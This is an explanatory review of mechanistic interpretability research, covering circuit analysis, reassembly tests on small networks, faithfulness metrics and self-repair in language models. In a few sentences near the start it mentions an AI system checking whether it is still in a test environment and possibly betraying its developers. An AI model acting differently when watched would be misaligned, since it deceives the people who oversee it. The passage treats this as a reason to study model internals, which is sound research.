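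The most ambitious of these arguments holds that there may be no faster way to predict what a complex system will do than to run it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, bases this argument on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip the steps between its current state and a later one. The Earth's orbit is not like this, because an astronomer can use a simple model to calculate where the Earth will be in a million years. The post's author cites ecologists who think that many ecosystems are irreducible, and he expects advanced AI systems to be similar, at least when they interact with a complicated environment. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits will not speed up the prediction.

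The author allows that coarse-grained models can still make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, though these predictions will be limited in scope. The gas laws predict the pressure of a gas without predicting where any molecule will be. Biologists can predict that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many male as female offspring, though much else about those species remains unpredictable. He concludes that safety plans should rely on simple models of an AI system's incentives and on limits to what it can do.

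Several commenters accepted that nobody will predict an advanced AI system's every move without running it, but denied that this makes studying circuits useless. One gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. A person who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win, and could in principle learn this by studying the program's internals. Fine-grained study might similarly answer coarse questions about a more dangerous system, such as whether it checks if it is still in a test environment. The same commenter noted that running a system is a poor way to find out whether it would betray its developers, because the test gives it the chance to.

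Another commenter said that the argument proves too much, because humans are at least as complex as language models, yet people predict each other fairly well from goals, habits and knowledge. The author agreed, and said his main point was that it is difficult to identify a person's intentions from access to the brain alone. That is a much weaker claim than irreducibility. A third objection was that predictability comes in degrees, so dividing systems into reducible and irreducible ones hides what matters. Simplified models work very well in chemistry and much less well in ecology, and it is hard to know in advance which field interpretability will resemble.

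Irreducibility also gives no reason to prefer representations to circuits. If a system had no shortcuts of any kind, a reading vector would not provide one either. And according to the ecologists quoted in the post, people can often take a complex ecosystem apart and explain afterwards why it changed as it did, even if they could not have predicted the change. Anderson likewise held that being able to reduce a whole to its parts does not mean being able to rebuild it from them, which leaves room for the sort of explanation that circuit analysts give of a model's single answer.

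The post's main example of a bottom-up failure is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from its parts. Hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted it after a year, and the author blames its failure on irreducibility. A commenter who had worked in neuroscience thought mismanagement and hype could explain the failure just as well, and added that neural networks are far easier to experiment on than brains. One failed project is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

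### Two views of the brain

Zou and colleagues draw on a similar, older dispute in neuroscience. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain*, Barack and Krakauer (2021) distinguish between a Sherringtonian and a Hopfieldian view. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, explains thought the way he explained reflexes, by describing how particular neurons pass signals to each other along particular connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains thought by the activity of whole populations of neurons. It treats the state of a population as a point in a many-dimensional space, and thinking as movement through such spaces or transformation from one to another.

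Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view. They accept that single neurons matter, but place them at a different level of explanation. A window breaks because a ball hits it at a certain speed, and the throw explains that speed. In the same way, they say, population activity explains behaviour, and the neurons and their connections explain the population activity.

In one of their examples, monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to recognize or recall the sequence. Researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex and estimated the number of dimensions of their joint activity, meaning how many independent ways it could vary. The number was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This difference depended on neurons that respond in nonlinear ways to combinations of conditions, which are easy to dismiss as noise when looking for a clear role for each cell. The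 number of dimensions is a property of the population, since a single neuron doesn't have one in the relevant sense.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the Sherringtonian view has done well with simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones, and they see circuit-level analysis as its counterpart in AI. The parallel is suggestive, but it is a weaker argument against circuits than it first appears. Barack and Krakauer say that findings about populations count against the Sherringtonian view only if attempts to explain them through local circuits fail. They doubt that such attempts will succeed for thought, but a failure in the brain may only reflect missing data, a problem that artificial networks don't have.

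Barack and Krakauer also say that an explanation of behaviour has to identify how the brain transforms its representations, not just which representations it has. A reading vector for honesty identifies a representation, but not what the model computes from it. By their own standard, then, representation-level analysis also has to explain how one representation leads to the next, which is what circuit analysts have concentrated on.

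They also consider the possibility that circuits explain older structures, such as the brainstem and spinal cord, while populations explain the more flexible regions. Both spoke at a CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), so the question was evidently still open among neuroscientists when Zou and colleagues borrowed from the debate.

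### What neuroscientists' methods find in a computer chip

It is hard to tell whether a method for studying brains works, because nobody knows the right answer to check its results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version powered an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. A simulation based on this map was accurate enough to run old video games.

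Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into a permanent "on" state, and checked whether the system still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. The results were:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped working | 1,565 |
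| One game stopped working | 186 |
| Two games stopped working | 200 |
| All three games stopped working | 1,560 |

The transistors perform simple operations, for instance as parts of circuits that add numbers. Some are necessary only for *Donkey Kong* because, of the games tested, it alone needs their operations before its first frame. A neuroscientist who saw this pattern might wrongly announce the discovery of *Donkey Kong* transistors.

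Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as visual neurons respond to particular sights, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were a side effect of the computation. A statistical method for finding which areas influence which others got some connections right, such as the effect of the registers, which store numbers, on the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, though, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

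Jonas and Kording also tried a method that resembles representation-level analysis. They recorded all the transistors at once, reduced their activity to six underlying patterns, and compared these with 25 signals of known purpose. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that indicates to the memory whether the processor is reading or writing. These are real and important variables, and the method found them without examining transistors individually. Yet a person who knew only this would not know how the processor executes an instruction. Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists usually take such a match as a sign that the variable matters to the brain.

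The chip's parts do explain the whole. Engineering students learn how transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic on the contents of the registers. So although the study can look like a demonstration that parts don't explain wholes, it is closer to the opposite. Its methods failed, including one that worked on the whole population of transistors. Jonas and Kording draw the same conclusion, and blame the approaches that neuroscientists currently take.

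Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one addition, instead of starting a whole game. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one. Circuit analysts are better able to isolate an operation, since they can write prompts that differ in a single respect and copy activations between them. But they are worse off in knowing what to search for, because no one has a list of what a language model contains.

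The chip has another advantage that a language model may lack. People designed it in separate modules so that others could understand it, and it is about as close to Simon's nearly decomposable systems as a complex machine gets. Language models are not trained to have this modular structure. So the study shows that a bottom-up explanation can exist even when many respectable methods fail to find it, but not that one exists for every network.

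Jonas and Kording also consider what it would mean to understand part of a system. One possible standard is to describe the part's inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that a synthetic component could replace it. Surgeons can rarely try this with a brain region, but researchers can do it in a neural network with a few lines of code. This replacement is a strict form of the reassembly test because the researcher puts back only what the explanation describes.

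## Have small networks been rebuilt from their explained parts?

Researchers have passed some form of the reassembly test on several small networks and on one small part of a larger network, the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### Curve detectors written by hand

*Curve Detectors*, an article on these neurons, explains why they made a good test case. Researchers disagreed about whether networks represent properties of images that people can describe in words, but nearly everyone agreed that the first layers detect edges. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and artificial ones are easy to draw for experiments.

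In the follow-up *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from neurons that respond to lines and edges. They then built an artificial version without training, using a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers according to their explanation. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial curve detectors responded approximately like the natural ones.

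Nobody can turn a vague explanation into working weights, so this is much better evidence than a plausible label on a neuron. But a match on drawn curves doesn't show that the hand-written neurons would match the originals on photographs, or that InceptionV1 would still recognise objects with them in place. The family was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the family and had not been apparent from single neurons.

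### Addition on a circle

A stricter test needs a network small enough to explain from input to output. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs.

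The network turned out to place the numbers on circles and add their angles. For two inputs *a* and *b* and a modulus *P*, it works as follows:

1. The embedding turns *a* into the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*P*, and does the same for *b*. The whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to *P* − 1 go around the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
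3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*) and add up the results for several frequencies. The answer with the highest score wins.

The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. Each answer *c* gets the score cos(2π*k*(8 − *c*)/7), summed over *k* = 1, 2 and 3:

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
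| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The right answer is 1, because 8 − 1 is a full turn of the circle and every cosine equals 1. With *k* = 1 alone, the answers next to it would score 0.62. The other frequencies lower those scores. Modulo 113, with *k* = 1 alone, the gap would be much smaller, because the runners-up would score 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

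To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the trained network and measured the loss, the error that training tries to minimise:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the output that belong to the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the output with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
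| Remove the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

The explained part performed better alone than the whole network did, so the unexplained part was noise that slightly hurt performance. Without the explained part, the network performed worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

When a task has a known right answer, a reassembly test has to compare more than the answers. A pocket calculator would get every sum right without explaining anything about the network, so the cosine formula's low loss is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence is that the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for both right and wrong answers, and that removing the five frequencies ruins the network's performance.

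The explanation also accounted for an apparent case of emergence. The network got the training sums right early on but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quite suddenly learned to generalise. Researchers call this grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. They could therefore trace the network's sudden improvement to gradual changes in its parts, although they still had no way to predict when it would come.

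None of this is reconstruction in Anderson's sense. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people might do such sums with simple carries and that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.

### The same sums, different algorithms

An explanation of one network may not hold for another trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59. They call the method above the Clock algorithm, and it has to multiply cosines and sines together, which attention makes possible. When they fixed the attention so it could not vary with the input, the network still learned to add perfectly, but by a different method they call the Pizza algorithm.

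The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and checks which slice it falls in. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, as with 2 and 8 or 3 and 9, because the midpoint is then the centre of the clock whatever the sum.

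This weakness made the explanation testable. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero for particular differences between the two inputs, as expected from the algorithm. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91%, because one circle can work for differences where another fails. The network with normal attention showed no such dependence on the difference.

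With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores. The Clock formula accounted for about 75%, even though it was wrong about how the network adds. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought it was a good but incomplete explanation, and tried to explain the remaining quarter.

Most of their networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% had the circular embeddings that both algorithms need. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. These shares depend on a strict cut-off for what counts as a circle and on a deliberately wide range of attention strengths, so they don't apply to typical transformers.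 Still, even for a task as simple as modular addition, most of the solutions in this experiment remained unexplained.

In later work, *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same circular method in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and confirms by intervening on the weights that the network relies on this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which one-layer MLPs used every available frequency, as in the example modulo 7, while transformers used far fewer.

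Since even small changes to the training settings can lead to a different algorithm, each trained network needs its own check.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

All the tests so far compare a network with its explanation on average. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a harder standard, using the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced it.

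Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. For the list 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets 3.4 shares of attention against one for each 62, or about 53% of the total, which is just enough for the model to output 63.

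One can always prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Four was the longest length for which Gross and colleagues could do this. An explanation lets them skip cases. For instance, they proved that if such a network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related lists with four. The more of the explanation they used, the shorter the proof became, but the guarantee became weaker:

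| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation of what the head does | 70.2% | 2 million |

The network is as accurate in the last row as in the first. The missing 30 percentage points are due to what the explanation leaves out. Small errors tend to cancel out in ordinary ablation, but in a proof one has to assume that the unexplained parts take the most damaging values.

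Such assumptions cause more trouble as they accumulate. The head's attention comes from multiplying four matrices, and nearly all of the product follows one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Approximating the product by this pattern causes only a small error. But if each of the four matrices is simplified separately, a proof has to allow for their errors reinforcing each other as much as possible. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

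This matters a lot for larger models. If the worst case doubled at every layer, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Most purposes don't require a proof, and an explanation that holds on average is still useful. But it gives little assurance about rare inputs, which safety cases are often about.

Gross and colleagues did not fully explain even this tiny network. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the weights copy. But they found some evidence that better explanations give better proofs. In networks where the attention followed the simple pattern more closely, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee a higher accuracy.

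### Training a model to have fewer connections

The networks in the last three examples did arithmetic or compared numbers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI moved closer to real language models by training transformers to predict Python code. Ordinary models are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are in use, but Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

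The researchers started with a dense model. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, which discourages superposition.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level, freezing as many other components as possible at their average values. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since everything outside it stays frozen. To test whether it is necessary, they froze only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

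On average, the circuits have about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark.

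A circuit for closing brackets gave the best test of understanding. The model has to decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It does this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checking whether the average is high enough. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes:

- An unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list should raise the average, and the model should close a simple list with two brackets.
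- A very long nested list should dilute the average, and the model should close it with only one.

Both predictions were right for the complete model as well as the isolated circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made the second mistake. A program that always gives the correct answer would have failed this test, which required predicting the model's errors as well as its successes.

The three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand were favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still partly spread across several components that also do other things. Gao and colleagues also say that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

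The larger drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Increasing sparsity makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Making it bigger improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will train a frontier model this way.

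So they tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", simple maps that convert the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. They then changed a component of the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This shows that the two models represent some of the same information in corresponding places. It is not yet evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, because an ordinary reading vector for the type of quotation mark might have had the same effect.

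*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the dense models tested for comparison. This strengthens the case that sparse training does what Gao and colleagues hoped, and it confirms how different ordinary models are.

### What carries over to larger models

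These results show that the explained parts of a neural network can sometimes be combined to reproduce its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about scale, one of Anderson's two difficulties, because it would be careless to extrapolate from a circuit with 12 components to a model with a trillion weights.

Part of the problem is the amount of work. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that even their one circuit took a lot of manual effort. If a model had a million circuits and each took a researcher a day to explain, explaining them all would take about 4,000 years of work. People couldn't do that by hand, but perhaps automated methods could, and Gao and colleagues expect to need them.

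Interactions between the parts are a harder problem, and in these examples researchers mostly avoided it. They either chose a task that needs a single circuit or forced the model to have few connections, which makes it more nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Sparse models need a hundred to a thousand times more compute than ordinary models. Some of that difference may reflect how much ordinary models gain from tangled connections, but some is due to poor engineering. Current hardware and software suit dense models, and the sparse training procedure leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Nobody knows how much of the difference would remain if these problems were fixed.

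The researchers also knew what a right answer looked like, and often knew the relevant mathematics. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact circuit analysis would be difficult even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some have no known formula to look for. Researchers studying a concept such as honesty would have no formula to look for either.

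Gao and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to train a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, in the hope that the same kinds of circuit appear in models of every size. The other is to build a sparse counterpart of a frontier model for one narrow subject, such as deception or refusal. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Sparse and dense models make the same mistake with long lists, which is a small piece of evidence for the more hopeful view, but it comes from one task and from models far below the frontier.

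## Do the circuits found in larger models reproduce what the models do?

The networks that researchers have rebuilt from explained parts were tiny or had unusually few connections. With ordinary language models, researchers usually test only whether the circuit found for a single task reproduces the model's behavior on that task.

### Three tests of a circuit

This check measures faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour on a task remains when only the proposed circuit is left running. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as a ratio:

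faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

The score is often the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right next token minus its logit for a wrong one. Suppose this difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with every component ablated, and 3.3 with only the circuit running. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components reduce the logit difference, and a circuit that omits them can score higher than the full model.

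A faithful circuit can still be a poor account of the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either of them works. Each circuit would be perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that mentioned only one would be missing half of what the model does. They therefore add two criteria:

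- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If a researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform similarly, whichever components she picks.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. For every component, there is some set of other components whose removal makes this one matter.

After removing the one known circuit, the imaginary model still gets the answer right, but the explanation has no circuit left to account for it.

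### Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from the same 2022 paper. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, usually continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A simple procedure can solve it by finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

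Wang and colleagues found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output, at each stage looking for heads that affected the ones they had already found.

| Group of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
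| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name mover heads are switched off |

To test the circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not the information about which name is repeated. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit reached 87% of that. (They divided one score by the other directly, without subtracting a fully ablated score.)

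This is a good result for a natural task in an unsimplified model, but it covers only part of the model. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running and did not explain them. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

The circuit also failed the hardest test of completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole group, from both the circuit and the model left their scores close. But a search for the most damaging sets found some whose removal separated the scores by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire original score. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was easier to prove incomplete but at least as faithful as the full one, so measuring only faithfulness would have given no reason to look for the missing heads.

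Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads. To their surprise, switching off all three known ones at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the same function.

The explanation did help the researchers predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead didn't cause this problem. They admit that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

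Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with. But because the circuit is so well known, an AI agent that "discovers" it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of the circuit by GPT-5, which names the main groups of heads but credits the work to Anthropic rather than to Redwood Research, where most of the team worked.

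### Multiple-choice questions in a much larger model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the correct answer to the letter A, B, C or D.

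On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. This makes the task a useful example of an ability that appears with scale, although Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks it mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data.

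The researchers measured how much each head and MLP directly raised the score of the correct letter. Out of more than 5,000 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. They then ran the model on one question and copied in the activations of these 45 components from another question. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question.

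That is weaker than a full reassembly test, because the rest of the model was still running. The 45 components are the last stage of the process, and Lieberum and colleagues chose not to study how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct. They also used only six subjects in which it does particularly well.

They looked most closely at what they call correct letter heads. Each of these attends to the label of the right answer and copies it to the output. The researchers guessed that the heads find the label by its place in the list, such as "third item". They managed to compress the information that the heads use for this into three dimensions without any loss of performance on ordinary questions. Then they changed the format of the questions to see whether the compressed version still worked:

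| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | The heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | The whole model did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

So the description "third item" is only partly right. A program that followed it would handle any set of labels equally well, whereas the heads do not. Lieberum and colleagues outlined such a program, but said its variable names were correct only to a first approximation.

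Hendrycks and Hiscott count this study among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. It seems fairer to call it a success at finding the relevant components and a partial failure at saying what they represent. The failure matters more than the success to anyone who hopes to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Why removing one part at a time misleads

The backup heads in GPT-2 small turned out to be an example of a more general effect, in which a later head can partly make up for the removal of an earlier one. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer. When a researcher removes A, the score falls by only 0.6, because a later head B, which normally adds nothing, now adds 1.4. Removing B alone doesn't change the score, but removing both heads lowers it by 2.0.

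| Removed | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 |
| Head B | 0 |
| Both heads | 2.0 |

The separate effects add up to 0.6, less than a third of the joint effect. They are also a poor guide to which head matters in normal use, since A alone performs the task then, yet removing it appears to have little effect.

This can mislead an automatic search. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that one common method starts with the whole network and deletes connections one at a time if their loss does not hurt performance, which can leave out backup components. Such a search might delete any head whose removal lowers performance by less than 1.0. If it tests B first, it deletes B and keeps A. If it tests A first, it deletes A and then has to keep B, so the resulting circuit contains a head that does nothing in the intact model.

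McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how common such compensation is in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded how the direct contributions of all later layers changed.

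They found two kinds of compensation. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs that normally reduce the score of the model's top-scoring answer also reduced it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score, as in the example above.

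Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks with some redundancy. Research on self-repair continues in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

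### Does surviving damage count against circuits?

Zou and colleagues point to networks that keep working after researchers remove whole layers, and say that this robustness is "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account". It is incompatible with a circuit that is a single chain in which every link is necessary, but a circuit can also be two parallel chains or a chain with a backup.

McGrath and colleagues show how little machinery self-repair requires. In their toy model, a component *x* normally passes on an input *u*, and a second component *f* watches it:

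output = *x* + *f*, where *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise

In the intact model, *x* equals *u* and the output is *u*. Setting *x* to zero does not change the output, because *f* then supplies *u* instead. Even so, a two-part diagram fully explains the model's behavior.

The design of these networks also makes some robustness unsurprising. If one layer is removed, later layers still receive what the other earlier layers added to the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work on image-recognition networks with the same design, which found that most of the effective paths through them are short and that layers often do not depend on one another. In their own experiments, removing an attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged. They describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled, which is closer to Simon's nearly decomposable systems than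 to a system in which every part depends on every other.

A critic could object that this reply makes circuits too easy to defend. If a researcher may add a new backup every time the model survives an ablation, no result could count against the circuit. The objection is reasonable, and researchers can answer it by predicting the compensation before they run the ablation. The evidence that they can do so is mixed. Wang and colleagues were surprised by their backup heads, and their circuit was still incomplete after they had added eight of them. But McGrath and colleagues found that compensation is quite regular. At one layer, the size of the layer's normal contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the rest of the network compensated for its loss.

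The purpose of the explanation also matters. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" can mostly ignore the backup heads, because they do not normally move the name to the output. But if the goal is to remove a dangerous ability by switching off a few heads, backup heads matter because they might preserve the ability.

"Incompatible" is therefore too strong a word. However, the robustness of large models to removed layers does show that a short list of essential components is unlikely to explain such a model completely, and that researchers need to test components in combination.

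### One circuit, many scores

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how a researcher does the ablation. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested it with several reasonable methods and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

Several choices made a difference:

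- They could ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. Ablating connections gave much higher scores.
- They could replace an activation with an average or with its value on one other sentence. The average tended to give higher scores.
- They could ablate components at every word or only where the circuit does not include them. Ablating at every word gave lower scores.

The most worrying result came from the test that followed Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, by ablating connections at specific words. The typical score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did.

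The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on many individual prompts.

Part of the problem is that which connections count as part of a circuit depends on the kind of ablation used. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a very small transformer written by hand, so that its workings were known. It calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, while replacing its activation with one from another text changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit under the first method but not under the second. Once the researchers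 used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

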